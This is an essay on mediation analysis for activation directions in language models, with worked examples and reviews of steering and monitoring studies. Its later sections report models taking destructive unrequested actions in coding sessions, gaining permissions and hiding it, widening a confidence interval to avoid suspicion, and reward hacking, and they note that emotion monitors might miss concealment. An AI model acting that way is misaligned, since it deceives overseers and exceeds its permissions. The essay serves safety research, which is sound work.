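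One remedy is to return to probabilities. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied whether further training changes the accuracy of reasoning models by changing how they mix languages as they reason. They fitted a logistic model to 80,532 answers, then used it to predict the probability of a correct answer under three combinations of training and language mixing. In the developer's example, the matching combinations are the old model with its own calm, the new model with the old model's calm, and the new model with its own calm. In her four-cell table, honesty rises from 60% to 78% between the first and second combinations, a direct effect of 18 points, and from 78% to 85% between the second and third, an indirect effect of 7 points. The two effects add up to the total of 25 points because the second step starts where the first ends. Pearl's indirect effect instead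 changes calm in the old model, and is 10 points in the same table.

Lin and Jurgens computed their intervals by resampling whole questions 500 times. Their result for models trained on general translation into English shows why it matters to estimate the indirect effect itself. Overall accuracy hardly changed (−0.08 percentage points, with an interval from −1.08 to 0.85), but the estimated effect through language mixing was +0.56 points (0.34 to 0.80), and a direct effect of −0.63 points (−1.61 to 0.21) cancelled it. An analyst following Baron and Kenny's sequence would have stopped at the first test, because there was no clear total effect. The "proportion mediated" would be 0.56 divided by −0.08, or −700%, so with a total this close to zero, only the separate effects are worth reporting. The mediators in this study are features of the written reasoning, but the same calculation works for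 a projection.

### Running every scenario under both models

The regressions so far treat the old and new models' results as separate observations. The developer can do better, because she ran the same scenarios under both. Judd, Kenny and McClelland (2001), in *Estimating and Testing Mediation and Moderation in Within-Subject Designs*, worked out the analysis for psychology experiments in which each participant goes through both conditions. Write one equation for each model:

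Y(old) = i(old) + b·M(old) + error

Y(new) = i(new) + b·M(new) + error

Subtracting the first from the second gives

behaviour change = c′ + b × activation shift + error

where c′ is the difference between the two constants. X has disappeared, because every scenario received both values of it. Anything that raises honesty by the same amount under both models, such as an unusually easy scenario, has disappeared too.

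Calm may matter more in one model than in the other, so the full version adds a term for each scenario's average projection, the mean of its old and new values:

behaviour change = c′ + b × activation shift + d × (average projection − its mean over scenarios) + error

Now b is the mean of calm's slopes in the two models, and d is the new model's slope minus the old one's. Subtracting the mean over scenarios makes the last term average out to zero. Averaging both sides over scenarios therefore leaves

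mean behaviour change = c′ + b × mean activation shift

The left side is the total effect. The intercept c′ is the direct effect, and the slope times the mean shift is the indirect effect.

Judd and colleagues used these equations for a series of hypothesis tests but did not estimate the indirect effect. Montoya and Hayes (2017), in *Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis*, recast the method to estimate this effect as a product of paths, with a bootstrap or Monte Carlo interval around the product. Here, path *a* is the mean activation shift.

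Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the average-projection term. In *Identification of indirect effects in the two-condition within-subject mediation model*, Park and Park (2023) explain that Judd and colleagues took it as a sign that something moderates the effect, while Montoya and Hayes counted it as part of the direct effect. Park and Park allow a second indirect path, through the sum of the two mediator values. In their invented example, the path through the difference contributes 20 and the path through the sum contributes −9, so the total indirect effect is 11. I would not use the second path for activations, because its size depends on where the projection's zero lies, and subtracting an average activation before projecting moves that zero. Centring the term, as above, avoids the problem.

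Montoya (2023) notes in *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* that the paired design needs weaker assumptions about confounders than a comparison between groups, but has to assume that the first condition doesn't carry over into the second. A language model easily meets that assumption if it starts each run with an empty context, whereas few experiments on people do.

### The slope decides the split

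Here is the calculation for four invented scenarios, without the average-projection term. Training raised calm by the same amounts in both versions of the data, and honesty rose by 20 points on average in both:

| Scenario | Rise in calm | Rise in honesty, version A | Rise in honesty, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 30 | 25 |
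| Mean | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |

In version A, each extra unit of calm is associated with 10 more points of honesty. Calm changes by 1.5 units, so the indirect effect is 10 × 1.5 = 15 points, and the remaining 5 of the 20 points are the direct effect. In version B, the slope is zero, so the indirect effect is zero and all 20 points are direct. A slope of 20 would make the indirect effect 30 points and the direct effect −10.

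The averages are the same throughout. They show that training raised both calm and honesty, but not how much of the rise in honesty came through calm. The split between direct and indirect effects depends entirely on the slope, that is, on whether honesty rose more in the scenarios where calm rose more.

The slope is also the per-scenario correlation in different units:

slope = correlation × (SD of behaviour change / SD of activation shift)

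where SD is the standard deviation over scenarios. If one is zero, so is the other, and in this simple version the usual tests of the two give the same p-value. A paper might report that calm mediates 75% of the effect, and then add that activation shift and behaviour change correlate across scenarios, as if the second result supported the first. It is the same result. Independent support would have to come from somewhere else, such as new scenarios or an experiment that changes calm directly.

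The uncertainty also comes mostly from the slope. With 200 scenarios, the mean shift of 1.5 might have a standard error of 0.07 and the slope of 10 a standard error of 2. In Sobel's formula, the slope's uncertainty contributes 9 to the squared standard error of the indirect effect, and the mean shift's contributes about 0.5. Measurement noise also affects the split between direct and indirect effects. If the activation shift had a reliability of 0.5, a true slope of 10 would appear as about 5, and half of the indirect effect would be counted as direct.

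In a published example from workplace psychology, *Veiled to Express* reports that wearing a mask made employees more willing to speak up, and that a greater feeling of psychological safety explained this. For each additional point by which an employee's sense of safety rose, speaking up increased by a further 0.68 points (0.60 to 0.77). The indirect effect was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) and the direct effect was 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.08), which the paper interprets as full mediation. Dividing 0.10 by 0.68 shows that masks raised the feeling of safety by only about 0.15 points on average. The claim that this small rise accounted for nearly the whole effect depends on comparing employees whose sense of safety changed by different amounts.

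The shift must also vary across scenarios. If training raised calm by exactly 1.5 units in every scenario, the developer could not estimate a slope, even if calm had mediated the entire effect. If the shifts all lay between 1.3 and 1.7, she could fit a line, but its intercept would describe a scenario in which calm didn't change, which is far outside the range she observed.

### Confidence and abstention in Gemma 3 27B

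In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind pushed the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction. They gave the model factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

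To build the direction, Kumaran and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and computed each question's margin, which is the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token separately for 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, then subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical activation length at each layer. Then they added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, at four strengths from 0.5 to 2, while the model responded to 500 other questions.

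Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, with both figures averaged over layers 30 to 40.

The mediation analysis covers the same layers and has two mediators side by side. The first, the confidence shift, is the change in the margin compared with the same question without steering:

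M₁ = (change in the best answer's probability) − (change in the abstain option's probability)

The second mediator, the policy shift (M₂), is meant to capture a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. Kumaran and colleagues fitted two logistic curves relating the best answer's probability to abstention, one without steering and one with it. For each trial, M₂ is the gap between the two curves at that trial's confidence. Two regressions estimate the effect of steering strength on each mediator. A logistic regression of abstention on steering strength, M₁ and M₂ then estimates each mediator's effect on abstention and the direct effect of steering. To compute confidence intervals, they resampled whole questions 1,000 times, keeping all steering conditions for each question together.

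| | Through the confidence shift | Through the policy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to mediator (a) | 0.11 | −0.0038 |
| Mediator to abstention (b) | −5.15 | 56.6 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | −0.55 (−0.65 to −0.47) | −0.22 (−0.24 to −0.19) |
| Share of the total effect | 67.1% | 26.2% |

The total effect was −0.82 (−0.89 to −0.67) in log-odds, so each unit of steering strength multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 0.44. The direct effect was −0.32. Steering might have more effect on easy questions, and the model might also abstain on them less often, so Kumaran and colleagues repeated the analysis of the confidence path, controlling for each question's difficulty. That path's share was 71.0% when they measured difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy and 70.5% when they used Gemma's own accuracy.

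The two indirect shares in the table add up to 93.3% of the total effect, and the direct effect is another 39%. The three effects sum to −1.09, a third more than the total of −0.82 they are supposed to divide, because the outcome model is logistic. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that the relative contributions remain interpretable. The ranking of the two paths may well hold, but the headline figure of 67% for the confidence shift is less secure, since it falls to about 50% when calculated as a share of the three effects' sum.

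### Is the mediator another name for the outcome?

A bigger difficulty lies in how the first mediator relates to abstention. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding with Gemma, so the model always gives the option with the highest probability. It abstains when the abstain option is more probable than the best answer, which is to say when the margin is below zero. The margin under steering is the unsteered margin plus M₁. So, apart from ties, the model abstains exactly when

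unsteered margin + M₁ < 0

Kumaran and colleagues first adjusted the probabilities to match the model's accuracy. This adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so the most probable option stays the same.

The reported averages fit this account. Without steering, the best answer had a mean probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering moves the margin by about 0.11, so two units towards low confidence lower the average margin to about −0.10. At that strength the model abstained on two-thirds of questions.

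M₁ and a question's unsteered margin therefore determine the outcome exactly. The path from M₁ to abstention was almost certain to appear, and steering could change the model's choice only by changing which option was most probable. The 33% that the confidence shift leaves unexplained reflects the form of the regression, which has no term for the unsteered margin, so it cannot be evidence of another mechanism.

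The second mediator overlaps with the outcome in a different way, because the steered curve is fitted by regression to the steered abstentions. The curve also uses only the best answer's probability. If steering makes the abstain option less probable while the best answer stays at 0.37, the model will abstain less often at the same "confidence". The analysis will count this as a change of policy, even though under greedy decoding the model still chooses the most probable option.

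Much of the support for Kumaran and colleagues' reading comes from outside the mediation analysis. They use "confidence" and "policy" to describe what the model computes, not its circuits. The push worked best at intermediate layers, peaking at layer 31, and they take this as a sign that the model represents confidence before it forms its output. They also measured confidence in a separate phase with no option to abstain, so abstention could not be part of the measure. In GPT-4o, this earlier confidence predicted later abstention with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. In all four models they analysed, adding a verbal rating, in which the model judged how likely its own earlier answer was to be right, improved the predictions further.

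This is better evidence that confidence and abstention are related, because the data could have shown no relation. The relation is weaker in Gemma, the model that was steered. Adding the earlier confidence as a predictor alongside question difficulty raised the pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.026 to 0.084. A 0.1 rise in confidence went with 43% lower odds of abstaining, but most of the variation in abstention remains unexplained.

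Another of their experiments counts against using the margin as a mediator. They told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. Confidence measured during this task correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for confidence measured beforehand, and the threshold then seemed to have little influence. They concluded that the later measure was "post-decisional", meaning that it already reflected the decision to abstain, so they used the earlier measure to predict abstention. The mediators in the steering analysis, however, come from probabilities the model produced when abstaining was an option.

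The steering result doesn't depend on any of this. Adding the vector changed abstention by 59.5 points, which is strong evidence that the vector controls abstention. The 67% adds little, because it mostly reflects the fact that steering changed the probabilities from which the model chose. An alternative is to add the same vector while the model answers the questions without an abstain option, and use the resulting change in its best answer's probability as the mediator. This would be more informative because that mediator could turn out to be unrelated to abstention.

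## What must be assumed before the estimate counts as causal?

The developer's regressions will return an indirect effect for any data, even data in which calm has no influence on honesty. That number measures the causal effect she wants only if certain assumptions about how the data were generated hold, and she cannot check the most important one by looking at the data.

### Natural effects

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the effects through potential outcomes, which are the results a case would have under each condition, including conditions that never occur. In a given scenario, let M(t) be the calm projection under model t, where t is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. Let Y(t, m) be the share of honest runs when model t has its calm set to m. Then

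natural indirect effect: δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

natural direct effect: ζ(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

With t = 0, these are the two effects from the aspirin example. Setting t = 1 gives the indirect effect in the new model and the direct effect at the new level of calm. The effects are called "natural" because they use each scenario's own two values of calm, rather than one value for all scenarios.

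With the invented rates from the four-cell table, turned from shortcuts into honesty, the averages are

δ(0) = 70 − 60 = 10 and δ(1) = 85 − 78 = 7

ζ(0) = 78 − 60 = 18 and ζ(1) = 85 − 70 = 15

The total effect always equals δ(t) + ζ(1 − t), so 25 is either 10 + 15 or 7 + 18.

Ordinary test runs supply only the 60 and the 85. A regression estimates the other two cells from data on other scenarios. It predicts what the old model would do if it were calmer in one scenario by using scenarios in which the old model was calmer anyway. This is reasonable only if all these scenarios are alike in everything else that affects honesty.

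Using the notation Y(t, m) also means assuming that honesty depends on the value of calm and not on how calm reached that value. If raising calm by editing the activations affected honesty differently from raising it by the same amount through training, Y(t, m) would not be a single number.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues prove that data can reveal the average natural effects under an assumption called sequential ignorability. It has two parts, where T is the treatment, X stands for features of the scenario that were fixed before treatment, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "among cases that share the same":

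{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The first part requires the treatment to be as good as random among scenarios with the same measured features. The developer meets this requirement by running every scenario under both models.

The second part requires the same of the mediator. Under the new model, some deadline scenarios have high calm and others have low calm. A scenario's observed calm must not help predict how honest the model would be in that scenario if calm were set to any particular level. Imai and colleagues show that the product ab is the average indirect effect if both parts hold and the effects are linear with the same slope for both models.

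The remaining threat to a causal reading of the paired analysis is anything that makes training change calm more in some scenarios and also, without acting through calm, makes it change honesty more in those scenarios.

X can include only features that were fixed before the treatment, a restriction that matters a lot for language models. Suppose training also makes the model check its work more often, and checking raises both calm and honesty. Checking then confounds calm and honesty, but it can't be part of X because training changed it. When such a variable exists, the data alone don't determine the natural effects, even if the developer measures the variable perfectly. She needs an extra assumption, such as James Robins's condition that training has the same direct effect at every level of calm.

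### Assigning the treatment does not assign the mediator

Randomising the treatment protects an estimate of the total effect from confounding, but the political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha warned in 2010 that it doesn't protect estimates of mediation. Although randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, people within each group still differ in their level of the mediator, for reasons that may also affect the outcome.

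Imai and colleagues reanalyse a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public order frame lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.51 of those points appeared to be mediated by the importance students gave to public order. The experimenters randomised only which story each student watched, so a student's politics could have influenced both how much they valued public order and how much they tolerated the Klan.

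The developer is in the same position. She chose which model to run, but the level of calm in each scenario resulted from everything else about that scenario.

### A case of false mediation

Suppose training taught the model two unrelated habits: to write more evenly under pressure, which raises the calm projection, and to admit failure under pressure, which raises honesty. Calm has no effect on honesty. Both habits make more difference in scenarios with more pressure. Let U be a scenario's pressure, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

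activation shift = 1 + U

behaviour change = 10 + 10U points

| Pressure | Rise in calm | Rise in honesty | Rise in honesty if calm stayed at its old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The last column shows the truth, which the developer can't see. In the two columns she can see, the behaviour change is exactly 10 times the activation shift, so the regression returns a slope of 10 and an intercept of zero. The mean shift is 1, so the estimated indirect effect is 10 × 1 = 10 points and the estimated direct effect is zero. She would report full mediation, with a perfect correlation across scenarios, when the true indirect effect is zero and all 10 points are direct.

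Real data are noisier than this. If the shift also contained independent noise of variance 1, its variance would double to 2 while its covariance with the behaviour change stayed at 10, so the slope would be 10 / 2 = 5. The regression would then attribute 5 points to calm and 5 to other routes, which looks more believable than full mediation but is still wrong. With 200 scenarios, the 95% interval for the indirect effect would run from about 3.8 to 6.2 points, and more scenarios would narrow it around the same false value. If the noise came from measurement and the developer corrected for it, the slope would return to 10 and the regression would again wrongly attribute the whole effect to calm.

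Measuring the confounder helps if she measures it well. In the noisy version, adding the true value of U to the regression reduces the slope on calm to zero. But she would more likely ask a person or a model to rate each scenario's pressure. If the ratings equal U plus independent noise of variance 1, the slope on calm falls only to 3.3, and a third of the effect still appears to pass through calm.

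### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis gives up on proving that there is no confounder and asks how strong one would have to be to overturn the result. Imai and colleagues measure its strength by ρ, the correlation between the other causes of the mediator and the other causes of the outcome. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. Rewritten for the developer's paired data, their formula for the slope is

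b = (SD of behaviour change / SD of activation shift) × (r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)))

where r is the per-scenario correlation. In the noisy example, r is 0.71 and the mean shift is 1, so the slope and the indirect effect are the same number:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −5.3 |

All five rows fit the data equally well. The ordinary analysis gives the second row because it assumes ρ is zero, but in this example the fourth row is true. Unless something outside the data limits ρ, the indirect effect could be any number.

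The estimate reaches zero when ρ equals the per-scenario correlation, which gives the developer a quick check. Imai and colleagues also show that ρ² equals the share of otherwise unexplained variation in the mediator that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. A correlation of 0.3 could therefore come entirely from a confounder that accounts for 30% of the unexplained variation in each. Scenario difficulty or time pressure could easily be that strong.

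Knowledge of the subject can make the analysis more useful by suggesting the likely sign of ρ. In the Klan study, the estimated indirect effect would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68. Political conservatism, the confounder that worried Imai and colleagues, probably goes with both more concern for public order and more sympathy for the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so conservatism couldn't account for the result.

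However, the method only covers confounders that precede the treatment. It can show how much scenario pressure could distort the developer's estimate, but it doesn't cover other internal quantities that training changed along with calm.

### Which way does the arrow point?

The developer assumes that calm affects honesty. She could equally suppose that training made the model more inclined to be honest, and that the inclination raised calm. Swapping the two variables gives

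activation shift = constant + slope × behaviour change + error

In the noisy example, this slope is 10 / 100 = 0.1 units of calm per point of honesty. Honesty rose by 10 points on average, so 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of calm, the whole average shift, appears to come through honesty. The same data therefore support both "calm mediates half of the rise in honesty" and "honesty mediates all of the rise in calm", though neither claim is true here. Both regressions explain half of the variance, because R² with one predictor is the squared correlation, which is the same whichever variable is the predictor.

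The regression can't establish whether the mediator affects the outcome or the reverse, so the order has to be justified on other grounds. Imai and colleagues point out that another psychologist might think opinions about the rally changed students' general attitudes, rather than the reverse. Measuring the calm projection at the last token of the prompt rules out the written reply as its cause. But by that token the model may already have computed something that favours an honest answer, and this could also raise the projection.

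### One treatment moves many directions

In a drug trial, the investigator might list a few plausible side effects, but a round of training changes millions of weights, and a projection onto almost any direction will change with them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured seven such projections at once to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

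They built directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence from four models before training. They then trained each model three times on each of four datasets and measured the average change along every direction over 115 neutral prompts. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in these changes across the 48 training runs. Runs that moved furthest along it mostly lost harmlessness and helpfulness and gained power-seeking.

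The seven directions overlap, and that alone could have produced this pattern. When Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap, a single axis still accounted for between 67.2% and 98.3% of the variance. The changes in the full activations, before any projection, were also concentrated, with five components accounting for at least 96.9% of the variance in every model. These figures come from comparing whole training runs, not scenarios within one run, so they don't show how closely calm and its neighbours would move together across the developer's 200 scenarios. Still, they make it unwise to assume that a training effect on one named direction is specific to that direction.

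Harmless training also moved the models along the axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics shifted the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Llama moved 72% as far when trained on the harmless answers as when trained on the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, those trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers.

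A monitor based on all seven projections still correctly classified 98.1% of saved model versions as dangerous or safe. Predicting this accurately requires no causal claim. Nghiem and colleagues say that the monitor doesn't identify the mechanism behind misalignment, and that the seven traits work as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate measures of behaviour.

When activation shifts are correlated, a developer can mistake a proxy direction for a mediator. A proxy direction tracks a behaviour only because it correlates with the representation that drives it. Suppose each unit of shift along a "caution" direction raises an honesty score by 10 points, while shifts along a "calm" direction have no effect. Training raises both by amounts that have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9 across scenarios. Regressing the change in honesty on the calm shift alone gives a slope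 of 9, and the developer would conclude that calm has a large effect on honesty.

Putting both directions into one regression should correct this, assigning 10 to caution and 0 to calm, if she measures caution without error. If her measurement of caution has a reliability of 0.8 and she measures calm perfectly, the slopes become 4.3 for caution and 5.1 for calm. Calm gets the larger coefficient despite having no effect, because it is correlated with caution and measured more accurately. Training also changed caution, so including it requires the extra assumption about direct effects. She also can only include directions she has thought of.

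### The dispute over emotion vectors

This problem underlies a disagreement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic published the model's system card, a technical report that accompanies a release. It includes an investigation of destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete, or altering a live database in response to a diagnostic question.

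The researchers cut off real internal transcripts just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue from there, first without steering and then while steering with various vectors. Vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for unpleasant emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia", had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious".

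The unsteered transcripts showed a matching correlation. Readings for pleasant emotions were higher, and readings for unpleasant emotions and rigour were lower, in the moments before a destructive action than in the moments before the model stopped to think in similar transcripts. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once and negative ones to stop and think. This should worry the developer, who hypothesises that more calm means better behaviour.

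Anthropic's heading for this analysis refers to representations "mediating" destructive actions, but the experiment doesn't decompose the effect of any treatment. It comes closest when it compares the final model with the base model, which had only the initial training on text. On matched text, the emotion vectors' activations were mostly similar in both models, while the rigour vectors' activations were higher in the final model. If M(1) and M(0) are nearly equal, the natural indirect effect must be small, however strongly steering changes behaviour. The emotion vectors are therefore poor candidates for mediating the effect of the later training on destructive actions, and the rigour vectors are better ones.

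Anthropic also had trouble attributing changes in misaligned behaviour to changes in activation more generally. The causal effects of individual features often changed during the later training.

Another part of the system card links desperation to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. According to the summary in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Hiranya Peiris, April 2026), readings on the desperation vector rose while the model repeatedly failed at a task and dropped when it found a way forward, even an illegitimate one. The system card presents this as evidence that negative emotion may drive bad behaviour.

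### Two readings of the same results

On the functional-emotions reading, the model has internal representations that function in some ways as emotions do in people, and these influence its choices. Anthropic argues this in its account of the emotion research, and says the representations matter whether or not they involve feelings. Desperation makes extreme measures more likely, so a developer could try to prevent reward hacking by monitoring desperation and steering the model towards calm.

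Peiris proposes that the model represents its situation instead, including how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be reversed. People describe situations in emotional language, so the emotion vectors pick up these representations too. The situation then corresponds to U in the false-mediation example, because it affects both the emotion reading and the behaviour.

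Steering can still work under this account. If the desperation vector points partly along the representation of having no options left, adding it will also move that representation and so change behaviour. Peiris worries about cases where one representation changes without the other. Steering towards calm might then change the model's tone but leave the dangerous choice as likely as before, and a monitor for emotions would not detect the remaining risk.

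Some arguments for the situational reading are stronger than others. Peiris notes that "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both reduced destructive actions, which makes sense if both put the model into a careful context. But both also made the model deliberate more, which under Anthropic's explanation is enough to account for the reduction. Peiris also sees a tension between unpleasant emotions preventing destruction in one analysis and preceding reward hacking in the other, but there's no reason to expect paranoia and desperation to have the same effects. Peiris replies that the theory becomes hard to disprove if every emotion can have its own effect. The situational theory has the same problem unless someone lists the situations and their effects beforehand.

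In another of Peiris's examples, the model could not complete a proof, and its readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented an incorrect one. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with wrong answers they believe are right. Peiris also cites Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments, in which adding desperation increased reward hacking without making the text sound desperate. This is evidence against functional emotions only if an emotion that affects choices must also show in the writing.

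### The proposed test

Peiris's most useful point is that Anthropic analysed different episodes with different tools. For two cases in which the model covered up what it had done, the system card reports results from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one case, the model gained permissions it shouldn't have had and wrote the code to disable itself afterwards. In the other, it saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The system card doesn't report emotion readings for these two cases, and for the failed tasks it reports emotion readings but no autoencoder features.

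Peiris proposes applying both tools to both sets of episodes. The predictions are roughly these:

| | Emotions drive the behaviour | The situation drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion readings during the self-disabling exploit | Present while the model builds the exploit and while it hides it | Present during building, then flat during hiding, while features for concealment stay active |
| Timing in the failed tasks | Desperation rises before features for reward hacking | Features for reward hacking become active before desperation or together with it |

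A flat emotion reading during the cover-up would be important for monitoring, because it would show that emotion vectors can miss a serious kind of misbehaviour. It would be weaker evidence about mediation, since desperation could still drive reward hacking even if it had no part in concealment. A strong reading would not show that emotions are the mediator either, because a proxy gives strong readings whenever it correlates with what it stands in for. Timing is also weak evidence, since one cause can produce two effects at different moments. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would take interventions.

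Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although Peiris notes that Anthropic may already have the results. The closest evidence concerns a much simpler behaviour, labelling text as positive or negative. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models and tested whether the models use them for this task. A classifier given only the eight projections could tell positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger.

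They then removed the part of the activations in the space spanned by the emotion directions and compared the effect with that of removing random spaces, adjusting the amounts so that both removals changed the activations equally. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, too small to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions contain much information about sentiment, but the models' answers depend on them only slightly more than on random directions.

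Khan and colleagues don't claim to have found a uniquely emotional mechanism, because the effect could come from sentiment information that the emotion directions share with other directions. Comparing against random directions can't distinguish these possibilities or answer Peiris's question. That question would require a comparison with directions for features of the situation, such as time pressure or the chance of being caught, removed in matched amounts.

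## What can a correlation across scenarios show?

Whether calm appears to carry the effect of training depends on whether honesty rose more in the scenarios where calm rose more. Researchers report several other results in nearly the same words. When a paper states that a direction "tracks" a behaviour, it may mean any of these:

| Result | One data point | What it supports in the developer's study |
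|---|---|---|
| Both averages moved | One version of the model | Training raised both calm and honesty |
| Projection and behaviour correlate across prompts | One prompt | The model is more honest on prompts where its calm projection is higher |
| Activation shift and behaviour change correlate across matched scenarios | One scenario, run under both versions | Training raised honesty more where it raised calm more |
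| Activation shift and behaviour change correlate across trained models | One trained model, averaged over scenarios | Training runs that raise calm more tend to produce more honest models |

Only the correlation across matched scenarios enters the paired regression. Each of the other results can hold when that correlation is zero or negative.

### Both averages moved

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen 2.5-7B play six economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give to a stranger. Before the game, the model received either no instruction or one of ten short instructions, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest. The altruistic instructions raised both a judge's rating of how altruistic the answers were and the answers' average projection onto an altruism direction.

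We would expect this correlation whether or not the direction affects the model's behaviour. An instruction to be altruistic changes the model's choice, its tone and the reasons it gives, and Sun and Zhang averaged the projection over answer tokens that contained all three. The result confirms that the direction responds to altruistic text.

The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. When Sun and Zhang added the altruism vector in a game about making amends, the ratings tripled but the sums offered rose by only half. When they added a forgiveness vector in a trust game, the model sounded more forgiving but made less forgiving choices. A paper that reported only the ratings from the trust game would get the direction of the change in choices wrong.

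Averages are more useful for ruling a mediator out, because a quantity that training didn't change can't account for much of training's effect. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described the users of AI as either helpful to others or exploitative. The models then played a trust game, in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. When the partner was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, models trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $3.70, against about $8.60 from the others, though both groups expected roughly $15 back for sending the full $10. The stated expectation of return is therefore a poor candidate for explaining the lower transfers in that condition.

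### Correlation across prompts

A study of many prompts can show more than a comparison of two averages, but the prompts differ in many ways at once. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, describes a direction that runs from a model's average activation while playing assorted roles to its average as the ordinary assistant. The study combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models whose opening answers lay further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers afterwards, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

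In that experiment, the roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The word "demon" shifts the projection and also implies how the model should behave. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the behaviour implied by the role prompts, with the projection playing no part.

A relation between levels also needn't hold for changes. In longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but barely predicted how far the reply moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10).

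### Groups and their members

Suppose the developer tests one version of her model on six prompts, three about deadlines and three about sales figures:

| Prompt | Calm projection | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Deadline 2 | 2 | 45% |
| Deadline 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Sales figure 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Sales figure 2 | 5 | 75% |
| Sales figure 3 | 6 | 70% |

Across all six prompts, calm and honesty correlate at 0.72. Within both the deadline prompts and the sales prompts, however, honesty is 5 points lower for each extra unit of calm. The overall correlation is positive only because the sales prompts produce both more calm and more honesty than the deadline prompts. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

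If a paper gave only the two group averages (calm of 2 with 45% honesty, calm of 5 with 75%), a reader might conclude that a higher calm reading goes with more honesty on prompts of the same kind. Inferring a relation among the members of groups from a relation between the groups is called the ecological fallacy. William Robinson's classic 1950 example used the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), yet foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

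The persona-vector study has a milder version of this problem. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues paired various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They report correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 between the projection just before the reply and the trait's strength in the reply. They also note that most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of system prompt, and that the correlations were weaker among prompts of one kind. The projection can distinguish a prompt that asks for evil from one that forbids it, but that difference is already clear from the prompt's text.

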